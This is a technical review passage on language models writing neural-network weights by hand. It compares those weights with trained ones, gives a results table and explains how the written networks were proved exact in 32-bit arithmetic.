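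A transformer may not be a sensible target for a language model that writes weights. Ok and Lee (2026) argue in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* that the transformer's design suits gradient descent and graphics cards. When they let a language model choose the architecture, mainly for multiple-choice questions, its design beat the best released transformer by the same language model and used about 1,800 times fewer parameters. Pretrained language models were still more accurate.

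Fixing the architecture in advance can make weights harder to write by hand than to train. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) had language models write networks from the rules of unpublished games. When the models could choose the architecture, their networks came close to their own Python programs but didn't surpass them. With a fixed architecture, 145 of 240 runs by the main models stayed below 50 per cent on new levels, although training could fit the same episodes in that network. The study also rebuilt 21 released transformers that language models had written for language tasks. In these, 99 per cent of the parameters were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two.

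### Written and trained weights in the same architecture

In the most careful comparison so far, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write 15 networks from plain-language descriptions. For ten of the tasks, they then tuned the learning rate and other settings and trained the same architecture, sometimes at four times the width. All were feed-forward, convolutional, recurrent or graph networks, so the results apply only indirectly to transformers.

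| Task | Training data | Test | Written | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luhn checksum | 10.2 million numbers | new numbers | 100% | 49.3–51.0% |
| Day of the week | 1900–2099 | other centuries | 100% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Roman numerals | 1–999 | 1,000 and above | 100% | 0% |
| Roman numerals | random selection | the remaining numerals | 100% | 95.8–97.3% |
| Distances in a maze, four times the width | up to 10 × 10 cells | 30 × 30 cells | 100% | 0.005–0.15% |
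| Check in chess | 20,000 positions | new positions | 100% | 88.9–89.1% |
| Sudoku validity | newly generated grids | new grids | 100% | 100% |

Several rows reflect missing information more than a weakness of training. The person who set the weights by hand had read the calendar rules, while the trained network saw only two centuries of dates, which other calendars also fit. Gradient descent also has no data for setting the weights on an input that is always zero in training. The checksum is clearer evidence of a weakness of training, because its training examples covered the same kind of numbers as the test.

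The team also proved 12 of the 15 written networks exact in 32-bit arithmetic, one of them after correcting a constant. The main method uses the fact that the 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$ exactly. If a layer's inputs and weights are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms in each sum add up to at most $2^{24}$, no partial sum needs rounding, whatever the order of addition. Short binary fractions work the same way after scaling. Checking the network's output on every allowed input then proves it exact. For an 8-bit calculator, that takes 327,680 inputs. The Luhn network has $10^{16}$ inputs, but its first layer can reach only 145 different states, and checking those is enough.

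The proofs also show where a network stops working. The shortest-path network is proved correct for distances up to 4,096. On a path with steps of length 5, it should therefore first fail at step 820, where the distance is 4,100, and it did.

Ordinary testing is a weaker check. When the team changed single weights at random, tests on 20,000 inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network inexact. The tests on 2,000 hidden examples are therefore good evidence that the written transformers are correct, but they don't certify it, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not certify any transformers. Their main method doesn't carry over directly to softmax, whose exponentials and divisions produce numbers that need rounding. They add that for a rule used on its own, an ordinary program is simpler than any network.

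### What a failed training run can show

Bhattacharjee and colleagues first claimed that gradient descent could not find the Sudoku rule. They withdrew the claim when a lower learning rate and 30,000 steps on fresh grids gave the result in the table, 100 per cent in every run. Several AdderBoard entrants saw accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters, which looked like a limit until others successfully trained networks with 296, 62 and 57 parameters. Zarechnev found that sharing one set of normalisation weights failed at a width of 6 but worked at a width of 5, so a failure in one network did not show that a slightly smaller one would also fail.

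A failed training run shows only that a particular optimiser, with a particular data set and budget, did not find suitable weights. Such weights may still exist, as we know they do for parity and the Luhn checksum. Only a proof that covers every choice of weights can rule them out. The theorems on sensitivity and checksums give reasons to expect certain kinds of training to fail even though suitable weights exist.

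Those reasons may no longer apply when the training data include the intermediate steps, as in the ALTA experiments with execution traces.
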